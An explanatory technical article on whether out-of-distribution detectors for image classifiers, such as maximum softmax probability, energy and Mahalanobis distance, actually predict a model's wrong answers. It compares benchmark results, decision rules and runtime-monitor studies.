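# Do out-of-distribution detectors find the internal representations that predict a model's failures?

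## Unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and what a detector could reveal

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input to a machine-learning model by how unfamiliar it is and flags those that score above a threshold. An OOD input comes from a different source than the model's training data, such as a scan from a new hospital's machine or a picture of an aeroplane shown to a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog". Engineers want these detectors because a trained model produces an answer for any input, often with high confidence, and a warning would let a person step in before a wrong answer does harm.

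The usual justification for out-of-distribution detectors concerns wrong answers, but the usual test, an anomaly benchmark, doesn't check which inputs the model got right. Researchers mix images from the training source with images from another dataset and measure how well the detector's score separates the two groups. Failure prediction means ranking inputs, familiar or not, by how likely a particular model is to be wrong on them. A detector could do very well on the benchmark and badly at failure prediction. Experiments can show how often that happens, but they make little sense without knowing what the detectors compute.

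### From an image to an answer

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. The picture enters as a grid of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The numbers inside the network for an input are called the input's activations, or its representation. The activations of the last layer before the output are the *features*, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers. $h(x)$ denotes the features of an input $x$.

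The output layer gives every class $c$ a raw score, the logit, by weighting the features and adding a constant: $z_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one,

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},$$

and the model's answer is the class with the largest $p_c$.

The simplest detector score is that largest value, the maximum softmax probability:

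$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c p_c(x).$$

A low top probability makes the input suspect. Although it is called a probability, the number can be far from the actual chance of a right answer. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. They defend the score only as a way to rank answers, since right answers tend to have higher values than wrong ones.

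Overconfidence of this sort led Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, to go back one step, to the logits. Their energy score is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_c e^{z_c(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant, the temperature, which can simply be 1. High energy means unfamiliar. The largest logit dominates the sum, so $-E(x)$ is roughly the size of that logit. With $T = 1$ the two scores obey a simple identity, $\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_c z_c(x)$, which shows what softmax throws away. Add 3 to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly as they were, while the energy drops by 3. Liu and colleagues argue that this overall level is worth keeping, because training pushes energy down on the training data. They give the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of its own test photographs and a picture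 of a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, which is much easier to tell apart. Over six unfamiliar datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, energy cut the share of unfamiliar images that slipped through from 51% to 33%.

The overall level and the contest between classes are different things, however, and a wrong answer often has to do with the contest. Three made-up inputs to a three-class model make the point:

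| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 5.02 |
| 8, 4, 3 | 0.98 | 8.02 |
| 8, 7.9, 0 | 0.52 | 8.64 |

Energy ranks the last input as the most familiar of the three. It is also the one where two classes are almost tied.

The Mahalanobis distance works on the features and ignores the output layer altogether. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, begin by running the $N$ training images through the finished network. For each class $c$, with $N_c$ images, they compute the average feature vector, and then one covariance matrix for all classes together:

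$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top.$$

A new input's score is its (squared) distance to the nearest class average:

$$D(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which the training images vary less. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. Moving two units from the class average along the first feature adds $2^2/4 = 1$ to the score, while moving two units along the second adds $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The formula uses neither the model's answer nor the true label of the new input, so a wolf whose features fall in the middle of the husky cluster gets a small distance even though the model's answer is wrong.

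In the test that Lee and colleagues describe most fully, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, maximum softmax probability rejected 32% of the house numbers and the plain distance rejected 55%. Slightly adjusting each input before scoring and using a weighted combination of distances from several layers raised the 55% to 96%. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights by training a small detector on validation samples, so the 96% figure is for a tuned system and is weaker evidence about the plain distance.

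A high score means a familiar input in some papers and an unfamiliar one in others. This choice doesn't affect the results, because flipping the sign only reverses the order of the scores.

### Two ways of being unfamiliar

An input can be unfamiliar because of how it looks or because of the class it belongs to. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. The distribution of inputs $P(x)$ differs between training and use, while $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given the input, stays the same. Examples include blurred images and a sketch of a dog shown to a network trained on photographs of dogs. In a new-class shift, the true class is not among the model's possible answers, so every answer is wrong.

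New classes and unusual examples of known classes are harder to tell apart than the symbols suggest. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) consider a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles. If it has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, a cat could be either a new class or an odd-looking member of the class "animal". They had the same problem when building a test set of new classes for ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are different labels, but nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a diver wearing one. To pick 637 classes without such overlaps, they spent 20 hours inspecting images by hand, followed by a six-hour review.

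Researchers also disagree about which shifts a detector should flag. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes new classes as the mainstream target, though some work also flags covariate shift because accuracy usually drops under it. One view is that a model should handle covariate shift and that flagging it is a mistake. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disagrees for severe cases, arguing that if the shift has destroyed the information needed for an answer, robustness can't help and the system should discard the prediction.

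In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) propose that a detector should reject an input if the deployed classifier gets it wrong and accept it otherwise. This seems to be the right criterion for anyone concerned with wrong answers. The detector should accept a sketch of a dog that a robust network classifies correctly, but reject the same sketch if a weaker network classifies it as a chair. The criterion determines whether each labelled test input should be rejected, and the result can change with the model, whereas the labels of an anomaly benchmark are fixed.

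### One score, two tests

Both tasks come from the same paper. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried using maximum softmax probability to predict whether a trained classifier would err on an example and whether an example came from a different distribution.

They measured success by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false alarms at every threshold. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The experimenter chooses which cases count as positive, so AUROC measures performance on an anomaly benchmark if the positives are inputs from another dataset, and failure prediction if they are inputs the model got wrong.

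On CIFAR-10, the score reached 0.93 for detecting the network's own errors and 0.95 for telling its test images from photographs of scenes. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has a hundred classes, the figures were 0.87 and 0.91. The same paper reports a much wider gap for a network that labels parts of speech, trained on *Wall Street Journal* text. There the score reached 0.96 for the network's own errors but only 0.61 for telling newspaper text from weblogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text, which made the anomaly test hard. Even so, the score was excellent for detecting this model's errors and nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar text.

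Researchers then studied the tasks separately. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) identify four research fields whose stated aim is to catch a classifier's failures: misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification. Each field has its own measures and baselines, and researchers seldom compare methods across fields. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish an "outlier label", which records whether an input is foreign to the training data, from a "failure label", which records whether the model got it wrong. They object that OOD detection researchers promise to predict the failure label but test their detectors on the outlier label. Under that test, a detector scores better for accepting familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

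Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, find that most work still treats OOD detection and failure detection as separate problems. They propose giving each input one score for unfamiliarity and another for trust in the answer, each with its own threshold. According to recent studies summarized in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned for OOD detection generally do less well at failure detection.

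Selective classification, the field in which a model may decline to answer, supplies the other measures needed. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pair a classifier $f$ with a selection function $g$ that equals 1 when the system accepts the answer and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts. Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, which for plain right-or-wrong scoring is the error rate:

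$$\phi(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(f,g)}.$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Varying the threshold produces a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared maximum softmax probability with a score based on how much the output varies when parts of the network are dropped at random. At 60% coverage, the same classifier had an error rate of 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second, because the two scores withheld different answers.

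### Ten inputs

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the model can get it right or wrong, which gives four cases. Averly and Chao divide these further, putting inputs from new classes in their own group because the model can never get them right. Suppose a model sees ten inputs, six familiar and four unfamiliar. It gets one of the familiar inputs and two of the unfamiliar ones wrong. A perfect OOD detector would flag all four unfamiliar inputs and nothing else.

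| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (accepted) | 5 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar (flagged) | 2 | 2 |

On the anomaly benchmark this detector has an AUROC of 1.0. As a guard against failures it catches two errors of three, lets the third through, and throws away two correct answers. (Those two must be cases of covariate shift, since a new class leaves no room for a correct answer.)

To calculate the detector's AUROC for failures, we pair each of the three wrong answers with each of the seven correct ones, which gives 21 pairs. In ten pairs, the detector flags only the wrong answer, as it should. In two, it flags only the correct answer. The other nine are ties and count as half each, so the AUROC is $(10 + 4.5)/21 \approx 0.69$.

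Suppose the detector instead gave a graded score, with a different value for each input and all four unfamiliar inputs still above all six familiar ones. Its benchmark result would stay at 1.0, but its result for failures could be anything from $10/21 \approx 0.48$, slightly worse than guessing, if it ordered every tied pair wrongly, to $19/21 \approx 0.90$ if it ordered them all correctly.

The detector is still useful here. Without it, the model errs on 30% of inputs. Rejecting the four flagged inputs lowers coverage to 60% and the error rate to one in six, about 17%, whereas rejecting four at random would leave the error rate at 30% on average. The model errs on half of the unfamiliar inputs and a sixth of the familiar ones. The gain comes entirely from that difference, because the detector doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones within either group.

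Because the gain depends on that difference, it can vanish even if the detector stays the same. A more robust model might get all four unfamiliar inputs right and still miss the one familiar input. The detector would still score 1.0 on the anomaly benchmark, but rejecting the flagged inputs would raise the error rate from 10% to 17%, because the system would discard four correct answers and keep the wrong one. The AUROC for failures would be about 0.28, well below chance. If instead the original model is used and all four unfamiliar inputs come from new classes, the model makes five errors. The same detector catches four of them without rejecting any correct answers, and its AUROC for failures is 0.90.

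The same divergence appears on real images, though it is smaller. Yang and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with the largest raw logit, averaging over 13 networks trained on ImageNet. The logit was slightly better at separating ImageNet test photographs from images of new classes, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.798. When they counted misclassified ImageNet photographs as images to catch, the logit did worse, at 0.841 against 0.869. They traced the reversal to the misclassified photographs. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically, but the raw logit made more of the misclassified photographs look familiar. That improves the result on an anomaly benchmark, because those photographs do belong to familiar classes.

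### Three things "reveal" can mean

The claim that a detector reveals a model's failures may mean only that the model's wrong answers tend to get more suspicious scores than its right ones. This is the ranking claim. We can test it without examining the network's internals, using a labelled test set and the model's answers. We label each input by whether the model got it wrong, instead of whether it is an outlier. Any result applies only to the model and mix of inputs tested, as the swings from 0.28 to 0.90 show.

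The information claim is that the activations the detector reads contain something that separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the detector's formula uses it. The natural test is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations with each answer labeled right or wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, ran the corresponding test for unfamiliarity. They trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how well any detector using those features could do. They expected a low limit because training a network only to tell trucks from cars doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If some of the dog's features happen to match those of a truck, the network may confidently call it a truck, and a distance computed from those features cannot recover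 information they don't contain.

For any score computed from the representation alone, the ranking claim implies the information claim, because a function of the activations cannot contain more information about the errors than the activations do. The information claim can hold without the ranking claim, because the information may lie in only a few of two thousand directions, and the Mahalanobis distance, which weights directions only by how the training features vary, may be dominated by the others. A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible probe would find.

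The causal claim is that what the detector picks up helps to produce the wrong answer. If so, the detector has found a causal feature, a part of the representation that changes the output in a predicted way when someone alters it. Neither ranking nor probing can establish this. Suppose a wildlife classifier was trained only on daytime photographs and is then given night photographs with a white timestamp in one corner. The detector flags these pictures because the timestamp shifts the features, but the model gets them wrong because darkness hides the animal. The detector's score ranks failures very well, yet erasing the timestamp lowers the score and leaves the answer wrong.

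A detector's score can change without any change in the model's answer. If a change to the features raises or lowers every logit by the same amount, softmax cancels it, so the probabilities and the answer stay the same. But the Mahalanobis distance can grow without limit along such a direction, and energy also changes unless the shift in the logits is zero. Such directions always exist when there are more features than classes.

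Yang and colleagues report that a standard network, ResNet-50, recognised a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence. By the energy score, the photograph was more familiar than over 99% of their new-class images. After they zoomed in on the bird, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the picture was now more familiar than only 84% of those images. This is only one example, but they also ran seven detectors on five copies of the network with random weights. These copies had no training data, so no image could be familiar or unfamiliar to them, yet the detectors still separated heavily blurred photographs from ordinary ones at better than chance. A score can therefore respond to a property of the images that the network never learned anything about, so it need not reflect what causes the network's errors.

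How much it matters whether the detector has found the cause of the errors depends on how it is used. A detector that responds to the timestamp is good enough for deciding when to call a human, as long as timestamps and darkness keep occurring together. If the next batch of cameras prints no timestamp, the detector will stop giving warnings even though the model still makes errors on dark images.

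## Why a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs still misses errors

In the ten-input example, a perfect OOD detector missed one of the three errors because the model had got a familiar input wrong. It is hard to design a single score that catches both such errors and unfamiliar inputs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* by comparing the best possible rule for rejecting errors with the best possible rule for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. The two rules depend on different quantities, and an input can pass one easily while failing the other badly.

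### The best rule for each job

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and rejecting an input costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the trouble of asking a person. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ given the input $x$. The best answer is the most probable label. It is wrong with probability $1-\max_y P(y \mid x)$, which is therefore the expected cost of accepting it. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the input, so it is the cheaper choice when

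$$1-\max_y P(y \mid x) > c.$$

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. With $c = 0.1$, the system should answer only if the top class has a probability of at least 90%. The rule doesn't depend on how common inputs like $x$ are.

Now suppose the only aim is to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and that each mistake costs 1. A share $\pi$ of all inputs is familiar, with density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and the rest have density $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Rejecting $x$ is a mistake if it is familiar, which has weight $\pi\, p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Accepting it is a mistake if it is unfamiliar, which has weight $(1-\pi)\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The detector should accept when accepting has the smaller weight, that is, when

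$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The density-ratio rule has a threshold of 1 if half of all inputs are familiar. It uses neither the labels nor the classifier's answer.

Nobody can apply either rule directly because the true probabilities and densities are unknown, so detectors use scores as substitutes for them. Maximum softmax probability estimates the quantity in Chow's rule. According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, an ideally trained energy score amounts to the density-ratio rule.

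### Two classes on a line

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves on a line. As a numerical example, suppose the classes are equally common and centred at −2 and +2, each with a variance of 1. Then $p_{\text{in}}$ is the average of the two bell curves, and the probability that an input $x$ belongs to the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$. Suppose also that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, so $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.05 throughout that range.

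At $x = 0$, halfway between the classes, the classifier can only guess. But familiar inputs have a density of 0.054 there, so the density ratio is about 1.1. At $x = 6$, the answer is almost certain because the left-hand class is much further away than the right-hand one, but the density of familiar inputs is only 0.00007 and the ratio is about 0.001.

| Input | Chance that the best answer is wrong | Density ratio | Chow's rule, $c = 0.1$ | Density-ratio rule, half familiar |
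|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.5 | 1.1 | reject | accept |
| $x = 2$ | 0.0003 | 4.0 | accept | accept |
| $x = 6$ | 0.00000000004 | 0.001 | reject nothing: accept | reject |

With these settings, the two rules reject regions that don't overlap. Chow's rule rejects everything between −0.55 and 0.55. It discards 6.8% of the familiar inputs but removes 76% of the errors on them, and the error rate on the rest falls from 2.3% to 0.6%. The density-ratio rule rejects everything below −3.66 or above 3.66. It discards 4.8% of the familiar inputs, almost all of which the classifier gets right, and removes fewer than one in a million of the errors. The error rate on the remaining familiar inputs rises slightly, from 2.28% to 2.39%.

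The density-ratio rule makes as few mistakes overall as any detector could in telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It rejects 63% of the unfamiliar inputs, compared with 5.5% for Chow's rule.

The regions do overlap when unfamiliar inputs make up more than about 52% of the total, because the density-ratio rule then also starts to reject the strip around zero, where familiar inputs are relatively sparse. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this case and think the overlap explains why maximum softmax probability is a respectable baseline for both tasks. However, maximum softmax probability cannot help with the region around $x = 6$, where the top probability is close to 1.

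### Rejecting both kinds of input

A system that should reject both errors and unfamiliar inputs needs both quantities. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for this case. They put a cost $c_{\text{in}}$ on rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ on accepting an unfamiliar one, and what is left of 1 on accepting a wrong answer to a familiar one. The system should reject when

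$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\left(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the label probability among familiar inputs. Setting $c_{\text{out}}$ to zero gives Chow's rule, and setting $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}$ to 1 gives the density-ratio rule. In the line example, with $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.05$, the left side is 0.47 at the ambiguous input $x = 0$, 0.013 at the ordinary input $x = 2$ and 37 at the remote input $x = 6$. The combined rule therefore rejects the ambiguous and remote inputs and keeps the ordinary one. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the same form, a weighted sum of the chance of error and the density ratio.

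Narasimhan and colleagues also show that the top softmax probability alone can be arbitrarily bad at this combined task. Suppose a classifier knows ten classes and assigns each a probability of 0.1 for some input. The top probability is 0.1 whether the chance that the input belongs to an unseen class is 1% or 99%, so no threshold on it can separate the two cases.

The combined rule penalizes accepting any unfamiliar input, even if the answer would have been correct. That makes sense for new classes but is harder to justify under covariate shift, where $P(y \mid x)$ is by definition the same as in training. If the inputs near $x = 6$ are just unusual members of the right-hand class, the best classifier labels them correctly, and Chow's rule is sufficient without a density.

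A trained network isn't the best classifier, though, because it has estimated $P(y \mid x)$ from examples, and the estimate may be poor where examples were scarce. Zhu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this matters. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability for detecting errors was 0.90 on ordinary test images and averaged 0.80 on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. So under covariate shift, unfamiliarity could still be a useful warning that the network's probabilities have become unreliable. The two rules can't establish whether detector scores provide that warning, so it has to be tested experimentally.

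### What happens to errors when a method improves OOD detection

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether popular OOD methods help find a network's errors on familiar images. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each. Some methods, including energy, only compute a different score from a trained network. Others change how the network is trained. LogitNorm, for example, rescales the logits to a fixed length during training, so the network can't become more confident by making them all larger.

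The table gives their AUROC figures on CIFAR-100. For new classes, these are averages over six other datasets.

| Network | Method | Detecting its own errors | Detecting new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.849 | 0.742 |
| | Energy | 0.768 | 0.764 |
| | LogitNorm | 0.796 | 0.825 |
| WideResNet | Maximum softmax probability | 0.885 | 0.780 |
| | Energy | 0.851 | 0.799 |
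| | LogitNorm | 0.822 | 0.866 |
| DenseNet | Maximum softmax probability | 0.862 | 0.768 |
| | Energy | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| | LogitNorm | 0.781 | 0.821 |

In every row, Energy and LogitNorm improved detection of new classes but worsened detection of errors. The same happened on CIFAR-10, with smaller differences. Zhu and colleagues also report that OOD methods worsened failure prediction on two networks trained on ImageNet.

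The energy comparison is cleaner because both scores come from the same network, whereas LogitNorm produces a new network that makes different mistakes. On CIFAR-10 it lowered ResNet110's accuracy from 94.3% to 92.6%, so some of the change may come from which images the network gets wrong.

Zhu and colleagues argue that separating familiar from unfamiliar images brings the confidence values of familiar images closer together, for both right and wrong answers. Their example is outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about added images from other sources. The results only partly support this explanation. Outlier exposure lowered the AUROC for detecting errors by one to two points on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference for two of the three architectures.

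Detecting errors and detecting new classes don't have to conflict, since better training can evidently improve both. Zhu and colleagues propose training methods designed to reach "flat minima", settings of the network's weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, using softmax for both tasks, this raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.941 for errors and from 0.899 to 0.938 for new classes. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.874 for errors but fell from 0.742 to 0.729 for new classes. Computing energy from that same network instead gave 0.802 for new classes, so better training doesn't make one score the best choice for both tasks.

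### Simulating the perfect detector

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asked how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector. They could simulate one because experimenters know which images in a benchmark come from another source. Experimenters can flag exactly those images and count how many of the network's errors are among them.

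They propose a different target, which they call *out-of-model-scope* detection. The scope of a model $f$ is the set of inputs that it gets right,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. A perfect monitor would reject everything outside this set, which is also Averly and Chao's criterion. In Guérin and colleagues' view, researchers took up OOD detection as a proxy for this task. They see little need for a proxy here, because anyone with a labelled test set can check directly which answers are wrong.

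The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers). Each collection was paired with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained adversarial images, which have small deliberate changes intended to make the network err. This gave 27 out-of-distribution datasets and, with two architectures (a DenseNet and a ResNet), 54 scenarios.

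Across the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector's median recall (the share of the network's errors that it flagged) was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of them. Recall was even lower under covariate shift and adversarial attacks. Precision, the share of flagged images that the network misclassified, was always 1 for new classes but considerably lower for the other kinds of shift.

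When the unfamiliar images come from new classes, a perfect detector catches all of them and misses every error on a familiar image, so its recall depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies for the same pretrained networks of 92% to 93% on CIFAR-10, 73% on CIFAR-100 and 88% to 89% on SVHN. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, a network with 93% accuracy makes 7 errors on familiar images for every 100 on new classes, so recall is $100/107 \approx 0.93$. At 73% accuracy, recall falls to $100/127 \approx 0.79$. Because the detector is already perfect, improving these figures would take a more accurate classifier.

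For covariate shift, the results also depend on how accurate the network remains on the changed images. Guérin and colleagues report a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images at several levels of brightness, including 93.7% on the original images. The last two columns below are calculated from these accuracies, assuming one brightened copy of each original image and a detector that flags every copy and no originals.

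| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Recall of errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 55.2% | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 0.91 | 0.62 |

At factor 2, four out of five warnings are for images the network classifies correctly, and the detector still misses a quarter of the errors. The detector is perfect in every row, and it becomes a more useful guard against errors only because the network gets worse. The example also shows that the OOD label can be arbitrary. Guérin and colleagues ask whether images at factor 2 should count as OOD, given that the network still classifies more than 80% of them correctly.

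### Which monitor wins depends on the target

Developers have to choose among imperfect monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six across the 54 scenarios. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used the features. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training features of each class and flags anything that falls outside. The other four were maximum softmax probability and energy, each with and without ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing the score.

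The comparison came out differently when monitors were scored on detecting errors instead of unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall of errors, but its recall of unfamiliar images did not stand out. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer for errors. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

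One weakness of this comparison is the choice of thresholds. For every monitor that needed one, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall), a threshold nobody can know before deployment. F1 can also be a poor guide, since 116 of 864 attempts to optimise it in Dang and colleagues' experiments ended with a threshold that rejected every image in the evaluation set.

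Developers usually fit monitors to all the training images, including those that the network misclassifies. Guérin and colleagues also tried leaving the misclassified images out. Their ResNet misclassified only 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but these few can greatly affect a monitor that draws a box around the training images' feature values. Suppose the correctly classified images of some class have values between 0 and 3 on one feature, and a single misclassified image has a value of 7. The box must stretch to 7, and the monitor then accepts a new image at 5 as normal.

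Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average recall of errors for a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77. This gain was small but consistent across the 54 scenarios ($p = 2.6 \times 10^{-9}$). Average precision stayed at 0.68, although a statistical test detected a slight decline. The change was tested only on this monitor because the others would have needed a threshold, so the result may not hold for monitors that use distances or softmax scores.

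### When every flag is a failure

There is a good argument for OOD detection when inputs come from new classes. The model has no correct answer to give, so each correct flag catches a real failure. A confidence score misses some of these failures, such as a new-class input at $x = 6$ on the line.

Experiments that count errors partly support this. *SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a monitor that stores typical activations for correctly classified training images and sets its threshold using the distances between these and the activations for misclassified ones. The paper tests how well the monitor detects errors in 38 experiments, 16 of them with new classes. In those 16, SENA and Outside-the-Box tied for the best average rank, ahead of energy and the largest logit, with maximum softmax probability last. When a network trained only on CIFAR-10's classes was shown house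 numbers as the unfamiliar images, the correlation between warnings and errors was 0.60 for SENA and 0.33 for softmax.

This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding, but they counted only errors on familiar images, whereas many of the failures here come from new classes. The thresholds may also have put softmax at a disadvantage, because Ferreira and colleagues set them using the training images, on which the network made few errors to learn from.

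The share of errors that a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector catches depends on how common new classes are. Anomaly benchmarks often contain thousands of unfamiliar images, but Zhu and colleagues point out that most inputs to a deployed system come from known classes. Suppose a system sees 10,000 inputs, of which 100 belong to new classes, and its classifier is 93% accurate on the other 9,900. It makes 693 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on new ones. A perfect OOD detector flags only the 100 new-class inputs, so its precision is 1, but it catches only 13% of the 793 errors.

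A real detector loses most of this precision. If its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it flags the other 5%, which is 495 inputs. If it also catches all 100 new-class inputs, and the model makes errors on the 495 at the usual rate of 7%, then about 135 of the 595 warnings are for wrong answers, or fewer than one in four. The defence is sound for a detector that makes no mistakes and faces only new classes, but it gives no reason to expect warnings about the errors that a model makes most often.

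### Does newer work agree?

Zhu and colleagues mostly used small images, and so did Guérin and colleagues, whose pretrained networks date from 2018. The main finding has nevertheless held up on a much larger scale. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. They measured how well each detector separated correct from incorrect answers on ImageNet. They also measured how well it separated unfamiliar images from those that the network had classified correctly, and from those that it had got wrong. They highlight three detectors:

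| Detector | Right from wrong answers | Unfamiliar from correctly classified | Unfamiliar from misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| KNN (distance to nearby training features) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM (statistics of activations in many layers) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM is about as close as a real detector comes to this case. It is good at recognising unfamiliar images, but its score is no better than a coin toss (0.50) at telling the network's right answers from its wrong ones. Krumpl and colleagues describe GRAM as robust to whether the network was right, and they regard this as a strength because they want a detector to respond to a change in the data and not to how hard an image is. That view is reasonable if the purpose is to notice new kinds of input, but chance-level performance is a serious defect in a detector installed to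 catch wrong answers.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li and colleagues argue that some OOD detection methods mistake uncertainty for unfamiliarity, while others mistake distance in feature space for unfamiliarity.

The result also holds for video, with one exception. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* compares scores on networks that recognise actions from video and optical flow, a record of how things move between frames. Maximum softmax probability detected errors better than energy on three of four datasets. On Kinetics-600, which has the most action classes, its AUROC was 0.87 against 0.80 for energy. On the fourth dataset, EPIC-Kitchens, the two scores were practically tied at 0.77.

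Guérin's group has moved towards using both kinds of monitor. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, study a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They distinguish a monitor for the operating conditions that the engineers specified, an OOD monitor for departures from the training data, and an out-of-model-scope monitor for signs that the network itself is going wrong. They still consider OOD detection at best a rough proxy for errors, but they now give it a separate role.

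The combined rule suggests that two scores should do better than one. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring AURC on a mix of ImageNet test images and images from new classes, counting every accepted new-class image as an error. When the new classes looked very different from ImageNet's, AURC was 0.098 for softmax alone and 0.214 for energy alone. Using softmax and the Mahalanobis distance together, with a separate threshold for each, lowered AURC to 0.077.

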